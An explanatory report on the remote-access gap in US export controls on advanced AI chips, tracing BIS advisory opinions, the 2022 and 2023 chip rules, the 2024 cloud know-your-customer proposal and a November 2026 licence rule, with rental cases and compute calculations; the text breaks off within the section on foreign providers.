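# Renting AI chips abroad: the remote-access gap in US export controls, from the AI Diffusion Rule to the November 2026 rule

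## How US controls on AI chips work, and what renting a chip means

United States export controls restrict the supply of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China and to companies headquartered there. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced these controls in October 2022 and enforces them. For about four years, they covered buying chips but largely did not cover renting them. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could pay a data centre in another country to run its work on the same chip over a network, which the rules call remote access. The remote-access gap is the lack of a general licence requirement for such rentals during those years.

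US rules bar INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, from buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence, but the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that it was using about 2,300 of them through a data centre in Indonesia to train AI systems for finance and science. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes this arrangement and a larger one, both of which were legal. In December 2025 the Chinese technology group Tencent agreed to pay a cloud company in Japan $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200s, a Blackwell model.

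Since 19 November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required anyone shipping advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad to have a licence if they know the data centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement does not cover smaller rentals or commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

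### BIS and its licences

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, says that only BIS decides whether they cover an item and what licence it needs. A licence is BIS's permission for an export or another regulated activity. The applicant describes the item, the recipient and the use, and BIS approves the application, approves it with conditions or refuses it. Before refusing, BIS sends the applicant its reason by letter and allows 45 days for a reply. BIS reviews applications for some transactions case by case and for others with a presumption of denial. The EAR also contain licence exceptions, which let exporters proceed without applying if they meet the stated conditions.

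An item that is "subject to the EAR" is under BIS's jurisdiction, but it needs a licence only if another provision requires one. For example, an advanced chip being shipped to a Japanese company in Japan is subject to the EAR, but the seller needs no licence unless the user or the use triggers a requirement.

The EAR control exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in the end use or end user of an item within one foreign country. If a Californian firm sends servers to Singapore, it exports them. If the Singaporean buyer sends them on to Malaysia, it reexports them. If the Malaysian owner then sells them to another company in Malaysia, it makes an in-country transfer.

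In its advisory opinions on cloud computing, BIS treated computing power as a service rather than a shipment, so renting out a chip did not count as a transfer. This reading fits the EAR's definition of an "item" as a commodity, software or technology, since an hour of a chip's time is none of these. The definition of a transfer might otherwise seem to cover renting, because a new customer on a server resembles a new end user.

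A sale inside the United States is not one of the three movements either, even when, as Tan points out, the buyer is the US subsidiary of a foreign parent. A Chinese company could therefore also rent chips in American data centres, though there is much less information about that practice. Tan guesses that Chinese companies prefer third countries because the US government has more power to collect intelligence at home.

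### What triggers a licence requirement

Some controls depend on where a chip is sent. The EAR sort countries into groups, and the most important here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China, with Hong Kong counted as part of China for these purposes. Under the chip rules, anyone who sends an advanced AI chip to a D:5 country or Macau needs a licence, whoever the buyer is.

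A control can instead apply to an end user. BIS keeps an Entity List of parties that exporters need a licence to supply, and it usually refuses to grant one. For advanced AI chips, it also applies a much broader headquarters test, which treats a company as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company operates. A Beijing company's Singaporean subsidiary therefore cannot receive H100s in Singapore without a licence. BIS says this requirement applied before the November 2026 rule and still applies after it, and calls the new control "a logical extension" of that requirement.

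End-use controls depend on how an item will be used. A long-standing one covers chips for supercomputers in China, and the November 2026 rule added one for data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale. Before then, an overseas lease to a Chinese company could pass every check, because the chips went to Indonesia or Japan, the buyer had its headquarters there, and running a commercial data centre was not a restricted use. The headquarters test applied to the company that received the chips, and the Chinese customer only rented access to them. Diversion is therefore the wrong word for these leases. It means unlawfully moving chips to a place or user other than the one declared, and the declarations for these chips could be accurate.

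Many of these controls apply only where the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden destination, user or use. Under the EAR, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that something is so. BIS infers that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids finding out, so a seller cannot protect itself by declining to ask.

BIS has recently relied on the broader part of its definition of knowledge, which covers what an exporter had reason to know. *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (Carlson, 2025) describes a $140 million resolution in July 2025 with an exporter of chip-design software over sales to China. The company pleaded guilty in a criminal case and settled with BIS. The BIS settlement was based on both what the exporter actually knew and what it had reason to know, including its awareness of a high probability. A $5.8 million settlement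 in August used the same reasoning. However, the knowledge has to be of something the rules restrict. Until November 2026, a seller that was certain its Indonesian customer would rent the chips to a Chinese company generally broke no rule, unless the chips were for weapons or military-intelligence work.

### Chips made outside the United States

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. A finished H100 can travel from Taiwan to a server factory and on to Malaysia without entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule brings such chips under the EAR.

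The version of the rule for advanced computing sets two conditions. First, the item must be the direct product of specified technology or software subject to the EAR, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is the product of specified US technology. A single major piece of such equipment is enough, including a testing machine. Second, the item must be a chip under control number 3A090, a computer that contains such chips under 4A090, or one of a set of related products whose numbers end in ".z". An item that meets both conditions is subject to the EAR if someone knows that it is going anywhere in the world. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the new rule, confirms that BIS kept this worldwide reach when it rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's unenforced licensing system.

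This jurisdiction stays with the chip after the sale. The Indonesian owner of a server full of Nvidia chips must follow the EAR when sending the server abroad or selling it to a neighbour. Well before 2026, BIS could also have used this jurisdiction to restrict remote access to foreign data centres, by writing limits into the licences it granted for chip exports. According to Tan, BIS historically did not use that authority.

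### Measuring a chip's computing power

The EAR grade chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Bit length is the number of binary digits a chip uses to store each number it works on. A chip typically performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so multiplying operations per second by bit length cancels out the difference.

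NVIDIA's (2023) data sheet for the H100 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the SXM version, which is for large servers. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips numbers that are zero. TPP uses the rate without sparsity, which is half as high, or 1,979 trillion, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832, or about 15,800. The 16-bit rate without sparsity, 989.5 trillion, gives the same TPP when multiplied by 16. The slower PCIe version, a card that fits ordinary servers, has a TPP of about 12,100.

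The B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, so its TPP is about 4,500 × 8 = 36,000. One B200 therefore counts as slightly more than two H100s.

Under the EAR's instructions for licence applications, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, applicants calculate a cluster's aggregate TPP by adding up the TPP of every chip. The threshold in the November 2026 rule is 12 million. If INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips each perform like a B200, the cluster in Indonesia has an aggregate TPP of about 83 million. Tencent's 15,000 chips total 540 million, as much as about 34,000 H100s.

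TPP is a theoretical peak, and chips run slower on real work. It also leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a good deal when thousands of chips work on one model.

### The parties to an overseas lease

Several companies usually stand between Nvidia and a Chinese customer. Nvidia supplies chips to a server maker, which builds them into servers with ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment. A data-centre owner provides the building, electricity and cooling. A cloud operator owns or leases the servers, runs the software that divides them up, and signs contracts with customers. One company may fill more than one of these roles. The largest American cloud companies often run their own servers in their own buildings, while a smaller operator may rent space in another company's data centre.

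Every sale of the hardware along this chain can be an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, and BIS can require a licence for each. No hardware moves in the last link, between operator and customer. Yet it is the operator that knows whose name is on the contract, while a chip maker two or three sales back may know only the server maker. Even the operator may not know who ultimately owns its customer, because shell companies can hide the owner, as Tan warns.

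### What the customer gets

The largest deals are for dedicated clusters, in which the operator sets aside hundreds or thousands of chips for one customer, sometimes in a data centre built with that customer in mind. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia under contracts of five to seven years. The operator keeps the machines and can in principle switch them off, but day to day the customer can use them almost as an owner would. It loads its own data and programs, trains what it likes, and copies the finished model out over the network, so it still has the model after the contract ends.

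Renting cloud servers by the hour gives a customer the same kind of control on a smaller scale. In April 2026, renting an H100 cost from $1.65 an hour on the marketplace Vast.ai to $6.88 on Amazon's cloud, according to CodeSOTA's price comparison *H100 SXM* (2026). At the lower price, a thousand chips for thirty days would cost about $1.2 million, if a customer could find that many free at once and close enough together to work as one machine. Hourly rental and dedicated clusters are both infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer rents computing hardware over a network and the provider keeps possession of it.

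Access to a finished model is much narrower than renting a chip. The customer sends a question or a document to a model such as a chatbot and receives the answer. The provider holds both the chips and the model and decides what the customer may do with them. Some providers let customers adjust a model with their own data, but customers can't use this access to train a large model from scratch on the provider's chips.

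In co-location, a company puts its own servers in someone else's building and pays for space, power and cooling. This can look like renting chips but is legally quite different. To co-locate H100s in Malaysia, a Chinese company would first have to acquire them, which the headquarters test prohibits without a licence.

The main concern behind the controls is training. To train a large language model, a developer divides an enormous calculation among thousands of chips. For weeks or months, the chips adjust the model's internal numbers, known as weights, and constantly exchange results. The developer does not have to be in the same country as the chips. Two of China's biggest technology companies, Alibaba and ByteDance, seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to Tan.

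How much a customer can do with a given rental is less clear. Tan considers INF Tech's 2,300 chips enough to fine-tune a frontier model, which means training an existing model a little further, but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That is probably right for the largest models. But the amount of training depends on time as well as the number of chips, so a customer with a contract for several years can run a smaller cluster for longer, or settle for a smaller model. Tencent's cluster, with 15,000 B200s, is also much larger than INF Tech's. Renting is inadequate when the chip has to be physically present, as in an autonomous weapon or a system for split-second battlefield decisions. Tan judges cloud access more than sufficient for training frontier models and for intelligence analysis.

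## Why renting computing power did not count as an export, 2009 to 2023

The legal position on renting computing power is much older than the chip controls. In October 2008 a company asked BIS whether the EAR covered cloud computing. BIS replied in January 2009 with an advisory opinion, a letter applying the regulations to the facts the company had described. BIS concluded that supplying computing capacity is a service and falls outside the EAR. It reaffirmed this in 2014 and did not reverse it in the chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023.

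### The 2009 advisory opinion

The company described customers who used the internet to store data or run programs on groups of connected computers. It could not see which programs they ran. It mainly asked whether such a service is subject to the EAR if the provider transfers no controlled software or technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) answered that it is not, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

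A provider can still be an exporter if it supplies more than computing power. Sending a customer software subject to the EAR is an export, although publicly available programs are exempt. Unpublished manuals, instructions and consulting can also count as controlled technology if they teach the customer how to use the machines. The National Law Review's *Cloud-Based Export Compliance* (2014) warned that cloud companies could unwittingly break the rules in this way. These risks matter less for large rentals of AI chips, since an experienced AI developer brings its own programs and needs little instruction.

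BIS also decided that the provider is not the exporter when a customer sends its results abroad, because the customer receives the main benefit. A trained AI model would seem to be such a result, so on this reasoning the provider does not export a model when a Chinese customer downloads it.

Providers also did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. BIS advised them to consider a user's location only if they knew that the user would be involved in certain missile activities.

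The EAR already contained one restriction on remote access. A licence exception called APP allowed exporters to ship some computers without a licence, provided that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, whether in person or over a network. BIS said in the 2009 opinion that this condition still applied when the owner used such a computer to provide a service not subject to the EAR. It exempted clouds in which work moves among many machines and nobody can tell which one a particular person is using. BIS therefore had a precedent for attaching access conditions to exported hardware, but the APP condition did not cover China.

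BIS warned the company that different facts might lead to different obligations. The opinion concerned pooled machines, but many later leases gave a single customer its own cluster for years. This weakens the argument about not knowing who is using which machine, but it does not affect the main argument, because the owner of a dedicated cluster also sends the customer no hardware.

### The opinions of 2011 and 2014

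The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a second opinion, "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports", on 11 January 2011, according to its archived list, *Advisory Opinions*. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, so the second opinion concerned the foreign staff of cloud companies more than customers abroad. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) criticized both opinions and called it odd that only the customer, never the provider, could be the exporter.

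The third opinion, of 13 November 2014, was about online stores whose customers run an application on the seller's server instead of downloading it. The requesting company asked whether the 2009 reasoning applied, and whether foreign governments could use controlled encryption software in this way without a licence. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered yes to both. The foreign user sends data to a server in the United States and gets processed data back, so the software is not exported. BIS added that technology might still be exported.

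This went further than the 2009 opinion because the encryption software was itself a controlled item. Sending a copy to some foreign governments would have required a licence, but letting them use it remotely did not. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* objected that a remote user works with the program exactly as if it were on a local hard drive. The same objection applies to chips, since a customer can train the same model on a rented H100 as on one it owns. But BIS's test was whether an item had been sent, regardless of the benefit to the user.

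### The statutory meaning of "export"

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, nine years after the first opinion. The act is now the main legal basis for the EAR, and its definitions fit BIS's earlier reading. The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2020) defines an export to include "the shipment or transmission of the item out of the United States", in any manner. The act defines reexports and in-country transfers as the EAR does. Exports and reexports also include releasing technology or source code to a foreign person.

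When a company in Beijing rents chips in Malaysia, the chips stay there. The customer sends data and programs to the data centre and receives results. The provider does not normally release chip designs or source code to the customer, so it does not export or reexport a controlled item.

The definition of an in-country transfer is harder to apply, because it covers a change of end user and the Beijing company might be a new end user. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in its October 2023 chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), that handing an item to a repair company or to a warehouse for storage is a transfer. But it is not a transfer if a technician repairs the item on the owner's premises and the owner keeps possession and control of it. A cloud provider also keeps possession of its machines. Whether it keeps full control of a cluster that one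 customer runs for five years is more debatable, but BIS did not treat such leases as transfers.

The 2018 act allows export controls to cover more than the movement of items. Its statement of policy also calls for control over "specific activities of United States persons, wherever located", for purposes that include preventing the spread of weapons and countering threatening military programmes. BIS can therefore regulate some services, but mainly those of Americans and American companies. To regulate a Malaysian or Japanese provider, BIS would have to rely on its jurisdiction over the chips.

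### The October 2022 chip rule

BIS began restricting AI chips by letter, shortly before it issued a general rule. In late August 2022 the Commerce Department ordered Nvidia to stop selling its A100, then its most important chip, to Chinese customers. *The AI Lockout* (Chen 2023) reports that the order threatened about $400 million in potential sales that quarter.

The general rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), followed on 7 October. It added advanced chips and the computers containing them to the bureau's control list, and tightened controls on items for supercomputers and chip factories. The bureau's announcement, quoted in Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), described the aim as limiting China's ability to "purchase and manufacture" certain high-end chips with military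 uses, a description that did not include renting them.

The new licence requirement for chips applied to exports, reexports and transfers to or within China, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Implements New Chinese Supercomputer and Semiconductor Manufacturing Export Controls* (2022). It did not at first cover Macau, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022) states, but BIS added Macau in January 2023.

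The 2022 rule therefore depended mostly on where the chips went. A Chinese company could still rent A100s from someone else outside China, or have its foreign subsidiary buy them for a data centre there. BIS later cited credible public reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using and operating data centres abroad.

### The October 2023 chip rule

BIS published its revision on 25 October 2023, and most of it took effect on 17 November. The first change was to the chips covered, because BIS had learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits could train AI models almost as well as the controlled ones. The 2023 rule placed a chip in the most tightly controlled class if its TPP was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area. The density threshold prevents buyers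 from getting around the TPP limit by using more chips that are small but powerful. The A100, with a TPP of about 5,000, is just above the 4,800 threshold.

BIS also extended the licence requirement to more countries, such as Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, because chips might pass through them to China. It generally presumed approval for buyers there unless they were headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Singapore and Malaysia were not among the added countries, so an ordinary buyer in either still needed no licence.

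The most important change for overseas data centres was the headquarters test. Even in countries where an ordinary buyer needed no licence, anyone supplying advanced AI chips now needed a licence if they knew the chips were destined for a company headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or for its subsidiary. BIS said it wanted to stop such companies from setting up servers abroad that Chinese companies could use to keep training AI models. It gave the example of a Chinese-owned cloud provider operating outside China.

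BIS had recognised that Chinese companies could train models abroad, but a Malaysian owner could still obtain the chips and rent them to those companies.

### Four transactions under the 2023 rules

The table compares four ways a Beijing company might try to get access to H100s. In all four, the company is not on the Entity List and nobody involved knows of a weapons or military use.

| Transaction | Licence needed? | Reason |
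|---|---|---|
| A seller ships the chips to the company in Beijing | Yes, with a presumption of denial | China is in Country Group D:5, so the destination triggers the requirement |
| A seller ships the chips to the company's subsidiary in Singapore | Yes | The subsidiary's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China |
| A seller ships the chips to a Malaysian owner, which leases them to the Beijing company | Generally no | The Malaysian owner receives and keeps the chips, and BIS regarded the lease as a service |
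| A data centre in the United States leases the chips to the Beijing company | Generally no | The chips stay in the United States, and the provider sends the customer no controlled item |

The sale to a Malaysian owner is the most open to argument. BIS counts a company as a party to a transaction if it is the "end-user", whose definition includes "ultimately uses the item". If the Malaysian owner has promised the use of every chip to one Beijing company before delivery, that company looks very much like the ultimate user. But an end user under the EAR must also receive the item, and the Beijing company never receives the chips.

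BIS's statements in 2023 support the narrower reading. One commenter on the 2022 rule had warned that Chinese companies could move their computing to machines in other countries, possibly including the United States, and asked how the controls fitted with the earlier cloud opinions. BIS replied that it was "also concerned" about IaaS and was still evaluating a regulatory response, but did not suggest that such rentals already needed a licence. Companies and their advisers continued to rely on this position. Chinese companies typically leased from data centres that non-Chinese companies owned and operated, an arrangement that complied with US controls, according to The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025).

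The lease inside the United States is legally simpler. An American provider could let a Beijing company use the same H100s that it could not ship to Beijing without a licence. At least one American company seems to have done something similar with A100s. *Loopholes Help Chinese Companies Get US Chips*, a summary of press reports from early 2023, cites an employee who said the company's lawyers believed the controls did not limit cloud computing.

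### Controls that could still apply to a lease

Providers were generally free to rent out computing power, but the controls on weapons still applied. Section 744.6 of the EAR restricts how US persons may help others develop or use certain weapons, even if they supply no item subject to the EAR. BIS confirmed in 2009 that this restriction covers cloud services. An American provider needed a licence if it knew its service would directly assist missile work in or by certain countries, including China, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere.

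Under this section, US persons are American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law, including their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. An independent Malaysian cloud company is not a US person, though an American engineer working there is. Even for US persons, the control applied only if the provider knew about the weapons work. A provider that could not see its customers' programs would rarely know, unless the customer's identity or some other warning sign revealed it.

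In October 2022 BIS added a further control on support by US persons, but it concerned the manufacture of advanced chips in China. According to BIS's FAQs, it covered authorising deliveries to certain Chinese chip factories, making those deliveries, and servicing equipment there. Renting AI chips to a Chinese software company is not one of these activities.

Controls on military end uses mostly apply to the supply of items. They could therefore affect a lease through the earlier sale of the chips, if the seller knew at the time that the chips were for a prohibited military use. Separate restrictions covered American support for Chinese military intelligence. In both cases, it was hard to find out what the customer was doing. BIS wrote in the 2023 rule that China's policy of military-civil fusion, which links commercial technology with the armed forces, made it much harder to identify purely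 civilian transactions.

Large AI clusters can meet the definition of a supercomputer in the supercomputer control. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or twice as many 32-bit operations, within 41,600 cubic feet. That is roughly the volume of a room 20 metres long, 15 metres wide and 4 metres high. In 2023, BIS asked whether ordinary commercial data centres might increasingly meet this definition.

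The control on supplying items for supercomputers applied to machines in Macau or a D:5 country, so a cluster in Malaysia was outside its scope even if everyone using it was in Beijing. BIS also could not easily treat the cluster and its users' computers in China as a single Chinese supercomputer, because it had explained that computers linked over long distances through the internet do not normally meet the definition of a supercomputer.

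The Entity List also had limited effect on renting. A listing requires a licence for exports, reexports and in-country transfers in which the listed company is a party, for example as purchaser or end user. For 28 listed companies connected with supercomputing, BIS also controlled certain foreign-made items that would go into products they made or ordered. But under the cloud opinions, a rental involved no new shipment or transfer of the chips, so there was usually no transaction for a listing to cover.

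Treasury sanctions are different because they can prohibit services directly, as BIS reminded cloud companies in 2009. But a company can be on the Entity List without being under such sanctions, so the listing alone did not make it unlawful to provide the company with a service.

### iFlytek

iFlytek, a partly state-owned company in Hefei that specialises in voice recognition, shows how little the Entity List did to stop renting. The US government added it to the list in October 2019 for its role in the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. iFlytek thus faced a barrier to buying American chips three years before the general controls on AI chips.

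In March 2023, two iFlytek employees told the Financial Times that the company was renting access to A100s, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls*. Employees said that renting was expensive but workable, and that iFlytek could train its systems on other companies' clusters, according to ForkLog's summary, *Media*. *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, treats the case as an example of how intermediaries had weakened the October 2022 controls.

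These accounts do not give the location of iFlytek's rented chips. If the chips were abroad, the arrangement resembled the Malaysian lease in the table. They could also have been in China, where AI-Galaxy, a Shanghai cloud company, rented out A100s it had bought before the ban. It charged $10 an hour for eight chips, or $1.25 each. Chips that had entered China lawfully could stay there, and renting them out over a network was not by itself a new transfer.

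Employees of SenseTime, a facial recognition company that the US government listed at the same time, told the Financial Times that it had used intermediaries to buy banned components. This route was legally riskier because the Entity List restrictions still apply if the goods end up with the listed company. SenseTime said that it complied with international trade standards.

Renting left iFlytek dependent on its suppliers and on US policy. Its chairman, Liu Qingfeng, later said the company trained its models on Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend 910B, to avoid the risk of losing access to imported ones. Development took longer as a result, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*.

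### The 2023 request for comments

The October 2023 rule did not restrict IaaS, but in it BIS asked the public how it might do so. The first question concerned customers who use rented computing to develop "large dual-use AI foundation models with potential capabilities of concern", meaning general-purpose models with both civilian and military uses. BIS suggested that it might identify these models by their number of parameters (the internal values a model learns) or by how much computing or data was used to train them.

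BIS asked what further rules were needed, whether cloud companies could follow them without changing their business too much, and how a provider would tell that a customer was developing such a model. The last question was difficult, since the company in the 2009 opinion could not see what its customers were running. Providers can measure how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but they can't tell from that what the customer is training or why. Elsewhere in the rule, BIS raised the possibility of know-your-customer requirements, which the Commerce Department developed into a proposal the following year.

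BIS's second question was whether it could exempt chips from the controls if hardware limits kept them from working together in very large numbers. In its example, up to 256 AI chips could exchange data quickly with one another, but data could enter or leave the group at no more than one gigabyte per second. Chips would use cryptographic signatures to identify the other members of their group. Such a limit would allow small and medium-sized training runs but make the largest ones impractical, whether the user owned or rented the chips. BIS asked for designs that would be hard to circumvent, and for estimates of their cost and the demand for them.

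Comments were originally due by 18 December 2023. BIS extended the deadline to 17 January 2024, according to the Federal Register's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items; Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

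## First reports of rented chips and the plan to identify cloud customers, 2023 to 2024

While BIS was considering rules for IaaS, journalists reported that more Chinese organisations were renting chips they could not buy, in some cases from the largest American cloud companies. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report large AI training runs. The department does not appear to have finished the rule. It would have given the government information without requiring a licence for rentals.

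### Chinese customers of American cloud companies

In 2024, The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google and Microsoft were offering to rent Nvidia chips in data centres outside China to Chinese companies, including AI start-ups. Smaller cloud companies offered the same service. Some were American, but many were European or Asian.

*Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips from Google and Microsoft* (heise online, 2024) summarises the report and cites Microsoft employees as saying that the company's servers included A100s and H100s. An informant said Google was confident that it was complying with US export controls. In June 2024, heise online also reported that ByteDance was renting Nvidia chips in the United States from Oracle.

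These reports relied largely on unnamed insiders. They showed that the chips were available to rent, but included little about how many Chinese customers rented them or what they used them for.

### Reuters' review of tender documents

Chinese public bodies often post tender documents for their purchases in public online databases. In August 2024 Reuters published a review of more than 50 such documents from the previous year, reprinted by VOA as *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*. At least 11 state-linked organisations had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Four of them named Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, but sought access through Chinese intermediaries.

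Seven of the 11 wanted Nvidia A100s, according to Reuters' companion piece, *List of Chinese entities who have turned to the cloud*. Most of the others wanted access to finished AI models. For example, a state-backed centre for chip-design software spent 600,000 yuan (about $84,000) on an overseas AWS account to use Claude 3, whose developer, Anthropic, does not allow access from China.

Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan, or about $28,000, on an AWS account with access to A100s and H100s. The Southern University of Science and Technology, also in Shenzhen, paid 196,000 yuan to use one server with eight A100s for four months. If that server ran all the time, each chip cost about $1.20 an hour, close to the $1.25 that AI-Galaxy charged in Shanghai. Tencent's 2025 contract in Japan was worth more than 40,000 times as much as either purchase.

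The largest request came from an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China, which wanted 500 servers with eight A100s each. Those 4,000 chips would have an aggregate TPP of about 20 million, above the 12 million threshold in the November 2026 rule. A company in Hefei won the contract in April 2024, but Reuters could not find out which cloud provider was involved. The US government put the university on the Entity List the following month.

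A tender document is weak evidence of what a customer used. Zhejiang Lab, a state-run research institute, planned to spend 184,000 yuan on AWS services but told the agency that it had not gone ahead. A vocational college in Fujian paid 85,000 yuan for an account that was supposed to give it access to clusters of more than 4,000 A100s. At AI-Galaxy's price, that sum would have rented 4,000 chips for little more than two hours. AWS said most of the contract was for skills training and that the cloud services in it used no restricted chips.

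The documents often do not show where the chips were either. Some A100s had entered China before the controls, so a contract with a Chinese supplier does not prove that a university used a data centre abroad. The review also covered only state-linked organisations. Private companies such as ByteDance do not normally publish tenders, so the review probably missed the largest customers.

### Know-your-customer rules for computing power

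Know-your-customer (KYC) rules are a possible response to the use of intermediaries. They already require banks to verify who is opening an account and find out who ultimately owns a corporate client. In October 2023 the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed similar duties for companies that sell computing power, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*.

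Under their scheme, the government would set a threshold for computing power and adjust it as technology changed. The threshold would cover customers developing the most advanced models and exclude most others. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers to the government.

Egan and Heim argued that regulating cloud access allows more precise control than restricting chip sales. An exporter has little influence over a chip after shipping it, but a cloud provider can limit a customer's computing power and suspend access at any time. Egan and Heim examined the implications for export controls in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, published in December 2023 while BIS was taking comments on the same subject.

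A provider may not see which programs its customers run. A threshold also partly avoids this problem, because the provider can calculate the most computing a customer could have done from the size and length of the rental. A customer could try to stay below the threshold by dividing its work among several providers, but this would make a large training run much less efficient because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Shell companies are a harder problem, because they could share one cluster while appearing to be separate customers.

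The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University began to set out the policy options in May 2023, in *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, by Hanna Dohmen, Jacob Feldgoise and colleagues. Under existing law, BIS could extend its controls on the activities of US persons, or the Commerce Department could use the president's emergency powers to require cloud companies to identify their customers. The department chose the second option.

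### The Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the proposal on 29 January 2024 as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The proposal was separate from the EAR and was based instead on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows the president to regulate many kinds of transactions with foreigners during a declared national emergency. The department therefore did not need to treat renting a chip as an export.

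Two presidents had ordered the department to write such rules. In January 2021 President Trump issued Executive Order 13984 because foreign hackers were renting American servers for attacks and moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added a requirement to report AI training and extended the identity checks to foreign resellers. Both orders concerned malicious cyber activity, so the proposal covered rented servers and storage of every kind and was not meant to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies.

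The proposal would have required every American IaaS provider to have a written customer identification programme. Before opening an account, the provider would have had to establish whether the customer and its beneficial owners were US persons. A beneficial owner was defined as an individual who owns at least 25% of the customer or has substantial control over it. If they all were US persons, the provider would not have had to do anything more.

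The provider had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and the internet addresses used to access the account. It then had to verify the customer's identity, using documents or other methods of its choice, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. Its programme had to set out when it would refuse, restrict or close an account if it could not verify the customer. The provider had to keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used, and certify its programme to the department every year.

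This information would have been useful for export controls, but it did not quite match the headquarters test, which depends on where a company's ultimate parent is based. The proposal would have required providers to identify the individuals behind a customer and the country under whose law the customer was organised. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company would therefore have appeared as Singaporean, and the provider might have had to infer the Chinese parent from the names of the subsidiary's owners or managers.

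The proposal made American providers responsible for their foreign resellers, foreign companies that open an account with a provider and sell the service on. A reseller had to run an identification programme to the same standard, and the provider had to give the department a copy within ten days of a request. A provider that knew a reseller had failed to correct a problem had to end the relationship within 30 days.

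If Shenzhen University's supplier, Yunda Technology, was reselling AWS services, the plan would have required it to verify the university's identity and keep a record. AWS would have had to make sure that Yunda had a suitable programme for identifying customers and report on it each year, but the university could still have used the A100s and H100s.

### Reports on large training runs

Providers would also have to report any rental that a foreign customer might use to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The report would be due within 15 days of the transaction or of the provider learning about it. A foreign reseller would report to its American provider, which would have to pass the report to the department within 30 days of the transaction.

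Each report would identify the customer and estimate the number of operations in the training run. It would also give the expected start and finish dates, the type of chip, the customer's arrangements for protecting the finished model's weights, and any serious security breaches in the previous four years. The department could then ask for more information.

The Bureau of Industry and Security left the exact definition of a large model to later rules. Executive Order 14110 had set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations, with further conditions on the size of the cluster. Few training runs were anywhere near that large at the time. An A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the 4,000 in the largest tender would have taken about two and a half years to reach the threshold, even at their theoretical peak:

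10²⁶ ÷ (4,000 × 312 × 10¹²) ≈ 80 million seconds

Therefore, probably none of the chip rentals that Reuters found needed a report under the provisional threshold. The identification rules would have covered the smaller rentals if an American company supplied the service.

### Foreign providers and the lack of a licence requirement

The proposal applied to US persons, defined much as in the EAR. It excluded the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies because commenters had argued in 2021 that including them would exceed the president's order. An American company renting out chips in Malaysia through a branch would have had to identify its customers, but its Malaysian subsidiary would not have had to unless it acted as a reseller.

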